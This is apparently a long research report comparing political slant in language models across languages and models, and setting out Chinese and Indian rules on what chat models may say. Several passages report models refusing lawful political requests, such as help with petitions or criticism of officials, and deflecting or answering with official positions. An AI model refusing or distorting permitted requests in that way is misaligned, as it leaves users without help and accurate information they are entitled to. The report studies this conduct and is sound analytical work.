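Comparing a model's answers across languages can mislead. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers differ little between Chinese and English, but only because its English answers are already very favourable to China. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models' answers in the same language, and by that measure DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most pro-China of the nine models in both languages.

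This can happen without anyone planning it. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence models, though the researchers expect them to try. State outlets rarely charge readers, while many independent publishers block AI companies or sue them, so the official version is often the easiest to collect. A smaller study of vaccination schedules suggested that public health bodies influence answers in much the same way. Fortune (2026) linked the findings to a separate test in which the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found a related problem in American models.

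### Borders and Taiwan

Territorial disputes are a simple test for slant because the question is short and the claimants often speak different languages. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch ran such a test in 2024 with a dataset called BorderLines. According to Kim and Kim's summary in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), the models took inconsistent stances depending on the language of the question. Those models are long outdated, but researchers still use the method of asking about a dispute in each side's own language.

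Kim and Kim tried to separate the effect of the question's language from that of the model's origin. They tested models built mainly for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, plus GPT-4. On factual questions such as "What is your country's name?", the answers mostly followed the language of the question. But "Japan" is a reasonable answer to that question in Japanese, since the person asking is probably Japanese. On four East Asian disputes, including the islands that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima, the model's origin mattered more, especially when its home country was a party to the dispute. This result is only suggestive because the study used 64 dispute questions and mostly small models.

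Taiwan's status is a harder case, since people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) put ten questions about it to 17 models in Chinese and in English. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed all ten in both languages. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 passed all ten in English but eight in Chinese, where their answers more often described Beijing's view. All six models from China did badly, in some cases because they would not answer.

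Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature. An answer passes only if it acknowledges the sovereignty of the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name) and avoids a list of phrases associated with Beijing. An answer that sets out both governments' claims without endorsing either could therefore fail. The scores measure agreement with Taipei's position, which a Taiwanese legislator could reasonably want to know, rather than neutrality.

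The evidence on language is also weaker than it looks. Ko reports a language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but only 12 of them have different scores in the two languages. Only DeepSeek Chat's gap is statistically significant, with five questions passed in Chinese and one in English, and even that depends on the choice of test. Ko's version gives a 4.6% probability of a gap that large arising by chance, while an exact calculation, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives 12.5%.

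Ko suggests that DeepSeek's developers may have tuned its English answers to spread Beijing's message abroad, but calls the idea speculative. A more mundane explanation may be that Ko wrote the Chinese questions in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan but not in mainland China, and that these led the model towards Taiwanese sources. Asking the questions again in simplified characters would help to settle which explanation is right.

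The most relevant result for India comes second-hand. Ko cites research at Johns Hopkins University in which answers to questions about border disputes were closer to India's position in Hindi and closer to China's in Chinese.

### Swapping the countries

A model can be consistent across languages and still hold countries to different standards. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with paired prompts in English. Its 61 scenarios involve war crimes and other violations of international law. In one, set in 2028, a country's forces bomb an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 civilians die. The model answers once with Russia as the attacker and Ukraine as the target, and once with the roles reversed. It has to classify the act legally, rate its severity, or argue for one side. Anthropic and OpenAI run related tests, but those compare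 political viewpoints rather than countries.

A second AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the two answers on wording, perceived severity, depth of argument, legal standards and who gets the blame. It scored each of the five from 0 (equal treatment) to 3 (a clear double standard), so a pair could score between 0 and 15. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 5,600 pairs in total. Three-quarters of the pairs involved countries in conflict or tension. The rest were controls that used either invented countries or uncontroversial pairings such as France and Germany.

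| Model | Built in | Real disputes | Controls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | US | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | US | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | US | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | EU | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | China | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 |

The gap column matters most because any two long answers differ somewhat. When the researchers reworded the opening line but kept the countries the same, answers on real disputes still scored 2.54 on average. Swapping the countries raised the score to 3.78, so about two-thirds of it was ordinary inconsistency. The gap above the controls was still clear in all seven models, and it appeared most in word choice. Of the 16 real disputes, China–Taiwan and Russia–Ukraine produced the most uneven answers, and Ethiopia–Eritrea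 produced the least uneven.

Much of the two Qwen models' unevenness came from engaging with one version of a scenario and rejecting the other. Qwen3.5-122B disputed the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the real-dispute pairs. Some of this may be realism, since an attack by one country may be plausible and the reverse far-fetched. When the researchers told the models to accept the stated facts, both Qwen models' scores fell. A low score can also be misleading, since GPT-OSS-120B did well partly because it refused about a fifth of the prompts and usually refused both versions.

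In the same study, the models favoured Ukraine over Russia in 86% of pairs with a clear lean, Israel over Iran in 89% and India over Pakistan in 72%. These figures partly reflect the judge, Claude. When the researchers hid the country names from it on a smaller sample, the lean towards Israel over Iran fell from 87% to 64%, while the lean towards India over Pakistan barely moved. An invented country, Aurelia, also came out ahead of another, Ferrum, in 76% of such pairs, so modest leans may mean very little.

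### Do models favour the country that built them?

Chinese models seem to favour China more than other models do. In Poli-Bias, the Qwen models were 1.63 and 2.43 points more uneven on scenarios involving China than on other real disputes, while no other model's difference exceeded 0.55. The rerun of DeepSeek V4 Pro is consistent with this. These results do not show that models put their home countries first.

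For *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked four models in March 2025 to rate world leaders and countries from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the American and French models did, and its ratings of Xi and of China rose when the question was in Chinese. But it rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and of the places on the list, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. France's Mistral did not particularly favour Macron. Grok, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy very highly while Musk was criticising him, so a model's answers do not automatically reflect its owner's opinions.

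Models did not always favor their own country's account of history. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) asked four models which of two national accounts was correct for each of 109 historical events. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American account over the Chinese one 81% of the time. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, also chose the American account more often, 71% of the time against China's and 64% against the Soviet Union's. Llama 4 Maverick, from the American company Meta, often rated both accounts equally correct. The samples are small, with only 14 events in the comparison between the US and China.

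Loaiza (2025) found stronger signs of home bias in ratings of press freedom. The six models tended to rate countries below a human benchmark, but five rated their home country higher than their other ratings would predict.

Training data can explain much of this mixture. Developers in Russia and China also train on large amounts of English text, which includes American accounts of history. The preferred answers and filters that a developer adds later can then shift the model towards the home country's account on the few subjects that matter most to its government. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on these models.

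### A model that nobody has localized

Localization means changing a model's language, tone, content or values for one country. Deciding against it does not by itself give everyone the same answers, because the training text already makes some answers depend on the user's language. Developers therefore have to work deliberately to achieve the "uniform neutrality" that Fisher and colleagues describe.

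The differences that training text produces between languages are also a poor substitute for localization, because languages and countries don't match one to one. A Russian speaker in Kyiv gets the Russian-language answer about the war. Two neighbours in Delhi who ask about the border with China, one in Hindi and one in English, may read different accounts, while the one who asks in English gets the same answer as users in London. Waight and colleagues had to restrict their audit to languages spoken mainly in one country because languages like English and Spanish are spoken in so many.

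Chupilkin's results look a little like the weighting by local opinion that Larry Sanger favours for Wikipedia, but the effect in the models is weak and nobody chose it. The models leaned towards Ukraine even in the languages of countries whose governments would not vote for it at the UN.

Waight and colleagues mention two ways developers could make the answers match, translating every question behind the scenes or training the model heavily for consistency. They add that this would remove the visible differences but leave the influence of powerful institutions in place. If a developer translated everything into English, for example, users everywhere would get the slant of English-language sources. Most of these studies use English as the yardstick, which is convenient but doesn't make English neutral.

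The differences that models pick up in training are small compared with those a developer can create on purpose. Salnikov and colleagues added an instruction telling each model that it was a Chinese patriot and should answer from China's perspective. The four models chose China's account over the American one between 14% and 24% of the time without the instruction, and at least 93% of the time with it. Asking them to be unbiased changed very little.

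## What does China require a model to say?

A developer can normally decide whether to give a model an instruction like Salnikov and colleagues' line about Chinese patriots. In China, the state makes part of that decision through an output mandate, a legal duty about what a model must say, must not say or must label. China was among the first countries to impose one on chat models, and officials have since specified it in detail, including the number of test questions.

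### The Interim Measures

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. A university or company that builds a model but doesn't offer it to the mainland public is exempt.

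Article 4 contains the political rules. Providers must uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. Almost any answer is compatible with words that broad, so the list of banned content matters more. It includes:

- calls to subvert the state or bring down its socialist system
- threats to the country's security or interests, and damage to its image
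- incitement to separatism, and anything that weakens national unity or social stability
- promotion of terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred
- violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information"

Incitement to terrorism is a crime almost everywhere. Harming the nation's image is a much wider category that could include a truthful account of a famine. The same article requires providers to make their output more accurate and reliable, but the Measures have no rule for an accurate answer that makes the country look bad.

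Article 9 makes AI providers responsible as the *producers* of what their models generate, so they can't argue, as a search engine company can, that somebody else wrote the content. If they discover illegal content, they have to stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities.

Article 17 also requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. Most public chat models probably qualify. According to the Library of Congress (2023), an April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply for the assessment before launch. The final article covers fewer services, doesn't mention launch, and leaves the details to other state rules. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) nevertheless read it as requiring approval before release,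 and they cite CAC statistics showing that 238 services completed the filing in 2024.

Penalties mostly come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC call for "technical measures", which in practice means blocking. China had already started blocking ChatGPT in February 2023.

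More than three years later, the Measures are still interim, and China has no general AI law. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI, but it deals only in general terms with research, ethics and risk monitoring. On 6 November 2026 the standing committee of the national legislature adopted laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctica, but the only AI item in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) is the committee's ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

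### A recommended standard with pass marks

The Measures ban certain content without specifying how often a model may produce it. A national standard sets that limit: GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Companies whose models are tested against the standard helped draft it, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as did universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

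The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard (a mandatory one is plain GB), so a provider doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. The introduction describes the document as support for filing, testing and evaluation, and regulators and outside evaluators can use it as a reference. The pressure to follow it comes from filing, because a company needs the CAC to accept its security assessment and can't be sure that an official would accept any method other than the published one.

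| Stage | What the provider does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Samples each source before and after collecting it | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Cleaning the text | Filters all of it, then checks samples by hand and by software | At least 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |
| Keywords | Keeps a list of at least 10,000 and updates it weekly | None |
| Output | Puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 listed risks |
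| Questions to refuse | Asks at least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | Asks at least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

A "source" can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, and it passes or fails as a whole. Suppose a foreign news site has 10,000 articles in Chinese and 600 of them contain banned content. That is 6%, which is over the limit, so the provider can't use the other 9,400 articles either, even if they are about football or the weather. A site that publishes a lot of official news is unlikely to have this problem. The rule therefore probably adds to the state media that Waight and colleagues found in training text, although it wasn't in force when developers trained the models they tested.

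An appendix lists the 31 risks. Eight are political or criminal and repeat Article 4 almost word for word, and nine are kinds of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, belief or sex. The other fourteen cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields like medicine. The keyword list must have at least 200 entries for each political or criminal risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums account for only 2,500 of the 10,000 entries, and the provider decides how to spread the rest.

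The 90% pass mark is more lenient than it may look, since the test questions are supposed to provoke bad answers and 100 failures in 1,000 are acceptable. But it is harder to meet in one respect, because the standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. A provider can't reach 90% by putting a strict filter on an otherwise unrestricted model. It has to train the model to answer acceptably, and the standard makes safety, in this sense, one of the main measures of quality during training.

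CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the State Administration for Market Regulation standard and its 2024 predecessor. It noted that many of the risks in the earlier document, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, are familiar internationally. The guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history, it said, are specific to the tightly censored Chinese internet. In the preface to its translation of the newer standard, CSET also doubts how far officials can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

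### Why a model can't just stay silent

The two banks of refusal questions in China's standard largely prevent a company from having its model decline every political question, as a cautious company might prefer. In the invented country discussed earlier, where the law forbade one account of how the nation began, declining to answer was the only response certain to be legal.

The first bank covers the seventeen political and discrimination risks, with at least 20 questions on each. In a sample of 300, the model must refuse at least 285.

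The second bank holds questions that the model must not refuse. They have to cover China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, again with at least 20 on each. The model may refuse no more than 15 of 300. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on the first bank but fail the second.

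A specialised model, such as a bank's customer service assistant, can leave out subjects it doesn't deal with, but it must then refuse questions about them. This is because the omitted subjects move to the first question bank, which covers what a model must refuse. A provider can therefore limit a model to mortgages, but it can't offer one that answers only the easy questions about Chinese history.

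The answers to the second bank must also avoid the 31 risks, and the standard separately calls for answers that fit common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". Each provider writes its own banks, and the standard includes no sample questions or model answers, so providers have to guess what an official would accept. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank that Pan and Xu quote, CAC teams auditing models focused strongly on high rates of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive queries. That wording suggests the auditors also cared about the content of the answers.

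A provider can still have its model refuse questions on the most sensitive subjects, as long as it can connect them to one of the seventeen risks. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Alibaba's Qwen had no memory of Tiananmen Square, where troops crushed protests in 1989. Refusing a schoolchild's question about a war hero or the shape of the country is much harder to justify.

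### Laws that settle the answer

A provider can find the expected answer to many of those ordinary questions in laws that aren't about AI. Article 4 bans whatever other laws ban, and the standard lists the same content as the last of its eight political risks.

The State Council's map regulations, in force since 2016, require anyone who publishes a map to draw China's borders according to an official template, and most maps need government review first. The template includes Taiwan, most of the South China Sea, and land that India's maps show as Indian. A model that draws or describes a map has one official version to follow.

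A 2018 law forbids distorting, smearing or denying the deeds of people the state honours as heroes and martyrs. It is a memory law, one that prescribes or punishes statements about historical events. Since 2021, serious insults or slander against these people can bring up to three years in prison. That year a court in Nanjing sentenced a blogger, Qiu Ziming, to eight months over posts questioning the official account of Chinese deaths in a 2020 border clash with Indian troops.

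*Separatism.* Under the Anti-Secession Law of 2005, Taiwan is part of China. The criminal code punishes incitement to split the country, normally with up to five years in prison. Discussing Taiwan isn't necessarily incitement, but the Measures also ban "undermining national unity", and a provider may well worry that a reply presenting Taiwan's status as an open question would violate that ban.

An older case shows how little room these rules leave for historians. According to the official account, five soldiers fighting the Japanese on Langya Mountain in 1941 jumped from a cliff to avoid capture, and two survived. Hong Zhenkuai, a historian and magazine editor, published articles questioning details such as where and how they jumped. In 2016, before the martyrs law existed, a Beijing court ordered him to apologise for damaging the men's reputation and honour.

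Suppose a student in Beijing asks a chat model whether the five men really jumped. The question is about history and heroic martyrs, two subjects covered by the bank of questions that the model must answer. Giving Hong's doubts equal space would be legally risky, and so would attributing them to him without comment. The provider's safest option is to have the model tell the official story as fact. That answer fully meets only one of the six meanings of neutrality, compliance with local law.

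### Refusals and wrong answers before 2026

Pan and Xu tested whether models from China behave as these rules would suggest. They drew 145 questions on Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually, and events that censors had removed from social media. They put each question about 100 times to nine models, four from China and five from the United States.

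When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

Some replies were completely wrong, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Others disputed the question or left out the main point, such as an account of internet regulation that never mentioned censorship. DeepSeek's replies were wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM were wrong about 8% of the time, within the American range, so the evidence on wrong answers is weaker than the evidence on refusals.

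These results could come from training text instead of deliberate restriction, since censors have removed a lot from the Chinese web. Pan and Xu made three comparisons to separate the two explanations:

1. They asked the same questions in English. If Chinese-language text were the main cause, each model should refuse much less in English. Refusals did fall, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.
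2. They looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that people can read about on Baidu, a censored search engine. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, so general caution or weak technology can't explain most of the gap.
3. They compared release dates. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested from before the Measures took effect, was also the one that refused least.

The comparison across languages is the most useful. The comparison with less sensitive questions can't fully rule out training text as the cause of the refusals, because censors have removed the sensitive topics from it. Still, a model that lacked information would be more likely to make something up than to apologise and decline. The comparison of dates rests on a single model, and Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness. They say the study doesn't prove that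 regulation caused the refusals.

### What newer models do

All nine of those models are out of date, but researchers ran several larger tests in 2026.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a paired-prompt test of requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as writing a statement or organising a petition. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the cities and government named. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. The table shows how often each group refused in English.

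| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to give one for Chinese cities, pointing the user to official channels instead.

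The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising other people (59.7%) than when it only expressed an opinion (32.6%). This held even for activities that supported the government, where refusals rose from 23.6% to 53.7%. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern among censors, who often left criticism alone but removed posts that could lead people to act together.

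The American models also refused more when the setting was China, even though the Measures don't bind them. This may be because help with a petition there could get a user into trouble. When the researchers compared political requests with other harmful ones, the Chinese models' extra reluctance on politics could easily have been due to chance. Randomly assigning the "Chinese" and "American" labels produced a gap at least as large 24% of the time.

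Counting only refusals also misses many unhelpful answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank by about 42 percentage points. But 23% of the political answers were deflections, such as sending the user to official channels or offering heavily qualified help, compared with 2% in English. Counting these as failures to help widened the gap again, though it was still smaller than in English.

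The other large test, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), covered opinions and facts rather than help with a task. It put hundreds of questions to about 25 models, including the latest from China. DeepSeek's newest model often refused to answer. The other recent Chinese models rarely refused, and often endorsed the government's position instead. In one exception, GLM-5.3 Flash said that China violates human rights and described the violations as extensively documented.

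Most models gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Ozerov's score is limited because it measures closeness to Beijing, and some of the official positions it counts may be correct. A reply can count as "pro-China" for describing the government positively from what he calls a Western liberal-democratic perspective.

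The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. The models gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

Liu's high refusal rates and Ozerov's low ones are compatible because asking for help with a petition is different from asking what happened in Tibet. Both results also fit the standard, which requires a model to answer ordinary questions about the country but lets it refuse requests that look like threats to stability. BaiChuan mostly declined to answer in 2023, whereas Ozerov's models often answered with the official position. A 5% limit on refusals would push developers toward this change, but the studies used different questions, and nobody has shown that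 the standard caused it.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The official purpose, under Article 1 of the Measures, is to promote the healthy development of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight. The standard's introduction adds that generative AI has created many new risks and that these require a common baseline.

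This case has some merit because the rules that ban separatist content also ban discrimination, protect personal data and give users a way to complain. The limit on refusals helps anyone who wants an answer about geography or health. Companies also learn more from published thresholds than they would from an official's telephone call. Supporters can add that every state restricts some speech, and that a company serving hundreds of millions of people has more influence over public opinion than any single newspaper.

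Critics reply that "security" poorly describes much of what the rules cover. Pan and Xu see the Measures as an extension of China's existing censorship, with companies again censoring on the state's behalf. They also argue that this kind of censorship is harder to notice. Users can see that a web page is blocked, but a chat model still gives a polite reply, which may be wrong. When a model avoids an event, people who already know about it lose little, but someone asking for the first time may never learn that it happened.

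Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, although three of the four models could tell such criticism apart from mobilisation about 95% of the time when asked to classify it. Even a supporter of the rules might accept their objection that these refusals deprive governments of information they could use, for example about corrupt local officials. The researchers suspect that companies may refuse too much because a forbidden answer would harm them more than an unnecessary refusal, but they can't rule out side effects of other safety training or the influence of the training text.

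### Outside China

The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They don't require a Chinese developer to restrict a model for users in Brazil or Kenya, but the restrictions often reach those users.

Some refusals come from filters on the developer's own servers. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with influence campaigns, included 200 requests based on criticisms of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of them before its Kimi K3 model could reply. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless political requests but only 18% of those critical of China, while Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% and 83%, respectively.

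Other restrictions are part of the model itself, so every copy has them. Ko cites research on DeepSeek's R1 in which the censorship persisted across languages and passed to smaller models that developers had trained on R1's answers. One would expect this, since the 90% test applies to output before any filter. The restrictions can also produce odd results. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

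Many people outside China now build on these models. *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (陈, 2026), published on a Chinese state news site, gives weekly usage figures for OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. In one week in late September 2026, Chinese models on OpenRouter processed 62.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and American models processed 14.2 trillion. OpenRouter's customers are largely software developers, so we can't infer much from these figures about how many people ask the models about history.

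Businesses abroad can weaken the restrictions. Ozerov found that telling a model it was working for a company in the United States, or running Chinese models inside software for coding agents, generally made the answers less favourable to China. Some developers have retrained versions of Qwen to remove the slant, with partial success. A school in Nairobi that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers avoids the kind of filter Moonshot uses, but still gets whatever the developer trained into the model to satisfy a regulator in Beijing.

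## What does India require, and who decides there?

A developer serving India must infer its duties from criminal offences that Parliament drafted for books, speeches and printed maps, rules on when an internet company is liable for other people's content, and letters from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). No Indian statute specifies what a chat model must say about the country's past, religions or government, and India has no equivalent of China's question banks or pass marks. Police, ministry officials and judges each apply some of these offences, rules and letters, and the judges disagree about how much the officials may decide.

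### Drawing the country

India comes closest to mandating specific outputs on its borders. The *Criminal Law Amendment Act, 1961* punishes anyone who questions the country's territorial integrity or frontiers, in speech, writing or pictures, in a way that harms or is likely to harm its safety or security. The maximum sentence is three years. In 1990 Parliament also made it an offence to publish a map of India that doesn't match those of the Survey of India, the national mapping agency, whether or not the map threatens safety or security. The penalty is up to six months in prison, a fine or both. A court can take up a map case only if the government complains.

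The home minister, Mufti Mohammad Sayeed, gave the reasons for the bill in the upper house, in a debate printed as the Rajya Sabha's *Criminal Law Amendment (Amending) Bill, 1989* (1989). Since 1966 the government had wanted publishers to submit their maps to the Survey of India before printing, and the Survey later sold outline maps that publishers could use without a check. Wrong maps kept appearing, and prosecutors could do little about them unless they proved bad faith or a threat to security.

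When the Rajya Sabha resumed the debate that evening, Ram Jethmalani, a lawyer who supported the bill, pointed out that the new offence would also cover innocent mistakes. He trusted a responsible government not to pursue them. He also thought the law couldn't reach foreigners who published maps abroad, but Shankarrao Deshmukh thought the words "whoever publishes" might apply to them. Deshmukh also complained that the bill didn't define "map". Sarojini Mahishi added that official bodies gave different figures for India's territory.

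These old quibbles now matter to a developer in California whose model draws a map for someone in Pune. A reply that only one person sees may not count as publishing. A member suggested adding "or a part thereof" after "a map of India", but the Act doesn't include those words, so a sketch of Kashmir alone might fall outside the offence. A written description of a border isn't a map, so it would be criminal only under the original 1961 offence, and a sentence on who claims and who controls each part of Kashmir hardly endangers the country's security. A model can therefore probably describe in writing some borders that would be legally risky to draw.

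Officials can use the map offence without prosecuting anyone. According to The Hans India's *Google asked to remove Chinese app for showing wrong India map*, MeitY and the Survey directed Google to remove Ablo, a video chat app with just over 10,000 downloads, from its Play Store. Ablo's map misdrew Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh, and left out the Lakshadweep islands. The notice cited the 1990 offence and the rule that internet companies must remove unlawful content once they know about it. The app disappeared from Google's store, and Indian users could no longer get it from Apple's.

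At a workshop in January 2025, the officials who hear users' appeals against platforms' content decisions asked the companies whether they could make sure that nobody in India sees a wrong map, as Agrawal (2025) reported in *Govt panel seeks auto blocking for flawed India map*. The officials did not order the companies to do this. A chat model's developer could meet such a demand by filtering generated images or by instructing the model to use the Survey's outline for every user in India.

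### Enmity and insult

Two offences about religious speech cover far more of what people ask a model about. Both date from the colonial penal code and are now in the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that replaced it in July 2024. Section 196 punishes anyone who promotes or tries to promote enmity, hatred or ill will between religious, regional, linguistic or caste groups. Section 299 punishes anyone who insults a community's religion with the "deliberate and malicious intention" of outraging its feelings. Both offences cover electronic communication and normally carry up to three years in prison, and neither section mentions truth as a defence.

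The requirement to prove intention protects historians from prosecution in India. In 2003 the American scholar James Laine published a book on Shivaji, the seventeenth-century Maratha king, that repeated a joke about the king's parentage. A mob ransacked a research institute in Pune where Laine had worked, the state of Maharashtra banned the book, and police opened a case for promoting enmity. The Supreme Court quashed that case in 2007. It held that prosecutors must prove an intention to cause disorder or incite violence, and that judges must read the book as a whole instead of picking out a passage.

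A chat model has no intentions that a court would recognise, so a prosecutor would have to charge a person. The easiest person to prosecute is a user who asks for an insult to a prophet or a goddess and then posts it. It would be very hard to show that anyone at the developer meant to outrage believers, because nobody there wrote the sentence. The case would be a little stronger if the company had received complaints about the sentence and left the model unchanged, but a company that keeps an answer because it believes it is accurate isn't acting out of malice.

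Complaints may matter more than convictions. A court needs the government's permission to try either offence, but anyone can complain to the police, who can investigate without that permission. In 2014 Penguin's Indian arm agreed to withdraw and pulp Wendy Doniger's *The Hindus* to settle a lawsuit by a Hindu campaigner. No court had found the book unlawful, and Penguin said the religious-insult offence made it hard to publish freely. A developer that gets a similar complaint about one paragraph can comply the same day, without a lawsuit.

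### Author or messenger?

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act of 2000 exempts an "intermediary", such as a phone network or a social media site, from liability for other people's information. This exemption, known as safe harbour, applies if the intermediary exercises due diligence and removes unlawful content once it has "actual knowledge" of it. The ministry's Information Technology Rules of 2021 (the IT Rules) define due diligence.

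A chat model fits this scheme badly because it composes its own replies. The Calcutta High Court considered this point in a commercial case between the online marketplace IndiaMART and ChatGPT's developer. According to the Indian law firm JSA (2026), the court compared search engines to directories but called ChatGPT "an active participant rather than a mere intermediary". It held provisionally that ChatGPT is an "originator" under the Act. Prime Legal's *Denying Safe Harbor* explains that a final ruling would need expert technical evidence. The court also thought Parliament would probably have to write new law.

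The government has not settled whether chatbots count as intermediaries. When a member of the lower house asked, the junior IT minister replied on 29 July that it depends on the service and what it does, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). A month earlier, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said that AI needs a new law because the world has changed so much since 2000, according to Azdhan's *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law* (2026).

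A developer's duties and liability depend on whether it is an intermediary or an originator. If it is an intermediary, it must follow the IT Rules and gets safe harbour in return. If it is an originator, it has no safe harbour for its model's words, much as a newspaper has none for its articles, but the rules for intermediaries don't govern those words either. A company can be both, for example when it writes the replies and hosts a public page where users share them.

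In March 2025, Indian users of X, Elon Musk's social network, put political questions to its chatbot, Grok. Tech Policy Press describes how they asked it to rate Prime Minister Modi's false statements and to say what part the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist organisation from which Modi's party grew, had played in the freedom movement. The RSS's part in that movement is a contested national narrative. The Wire reported that officials were trying to work out whether to hold responsible the user who wrote the prompt, the company that built the model or the platform that carried it. They had sent no formal notice at that point.

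### The 2026 amendment and text

On 10 February 2026 MeitY amended the IT Rules to deal with AI-generated material, and the changes took effect ten days later. Their central term is "synthetically generated information". According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), it covers audio, images and video that someone has created or altered by computer so that they seem real and pass for an actual person or event. It excludes routine editing and, in general, documents and teaching materials made in good faith.

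India requires a realistic video of a sixteenth-century battle to carry a prominent label and permanent metadata identifying the service that made it, but requires neither for text about the same battle, even if the text is wrong.

The takedown rule still covers text, however, because it applies to any unlawful "information", according to a comparison of the old and new wording by another law firm, Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2026). The table sorts the main duties, assuming that the chat service is an intermediary.

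| Duty | Realistic images, audio, video | Text answers |
|---|---|---|
| Label the content and embed metadata | Yes | No |
| Use technical tools to prevent unlawful synthetic content | Yes | No |
| Ask users whether an upload is synthetic (large social platforms) | Yes | No |
| Remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or official notice | Yes | Yes |
| Resolve complaints within 7 days, or 36 hours for many removal requests | Yes | Yes |
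| Make reasonable efforts against content listed in Rule 3(1)(b) | Yes | Yes |

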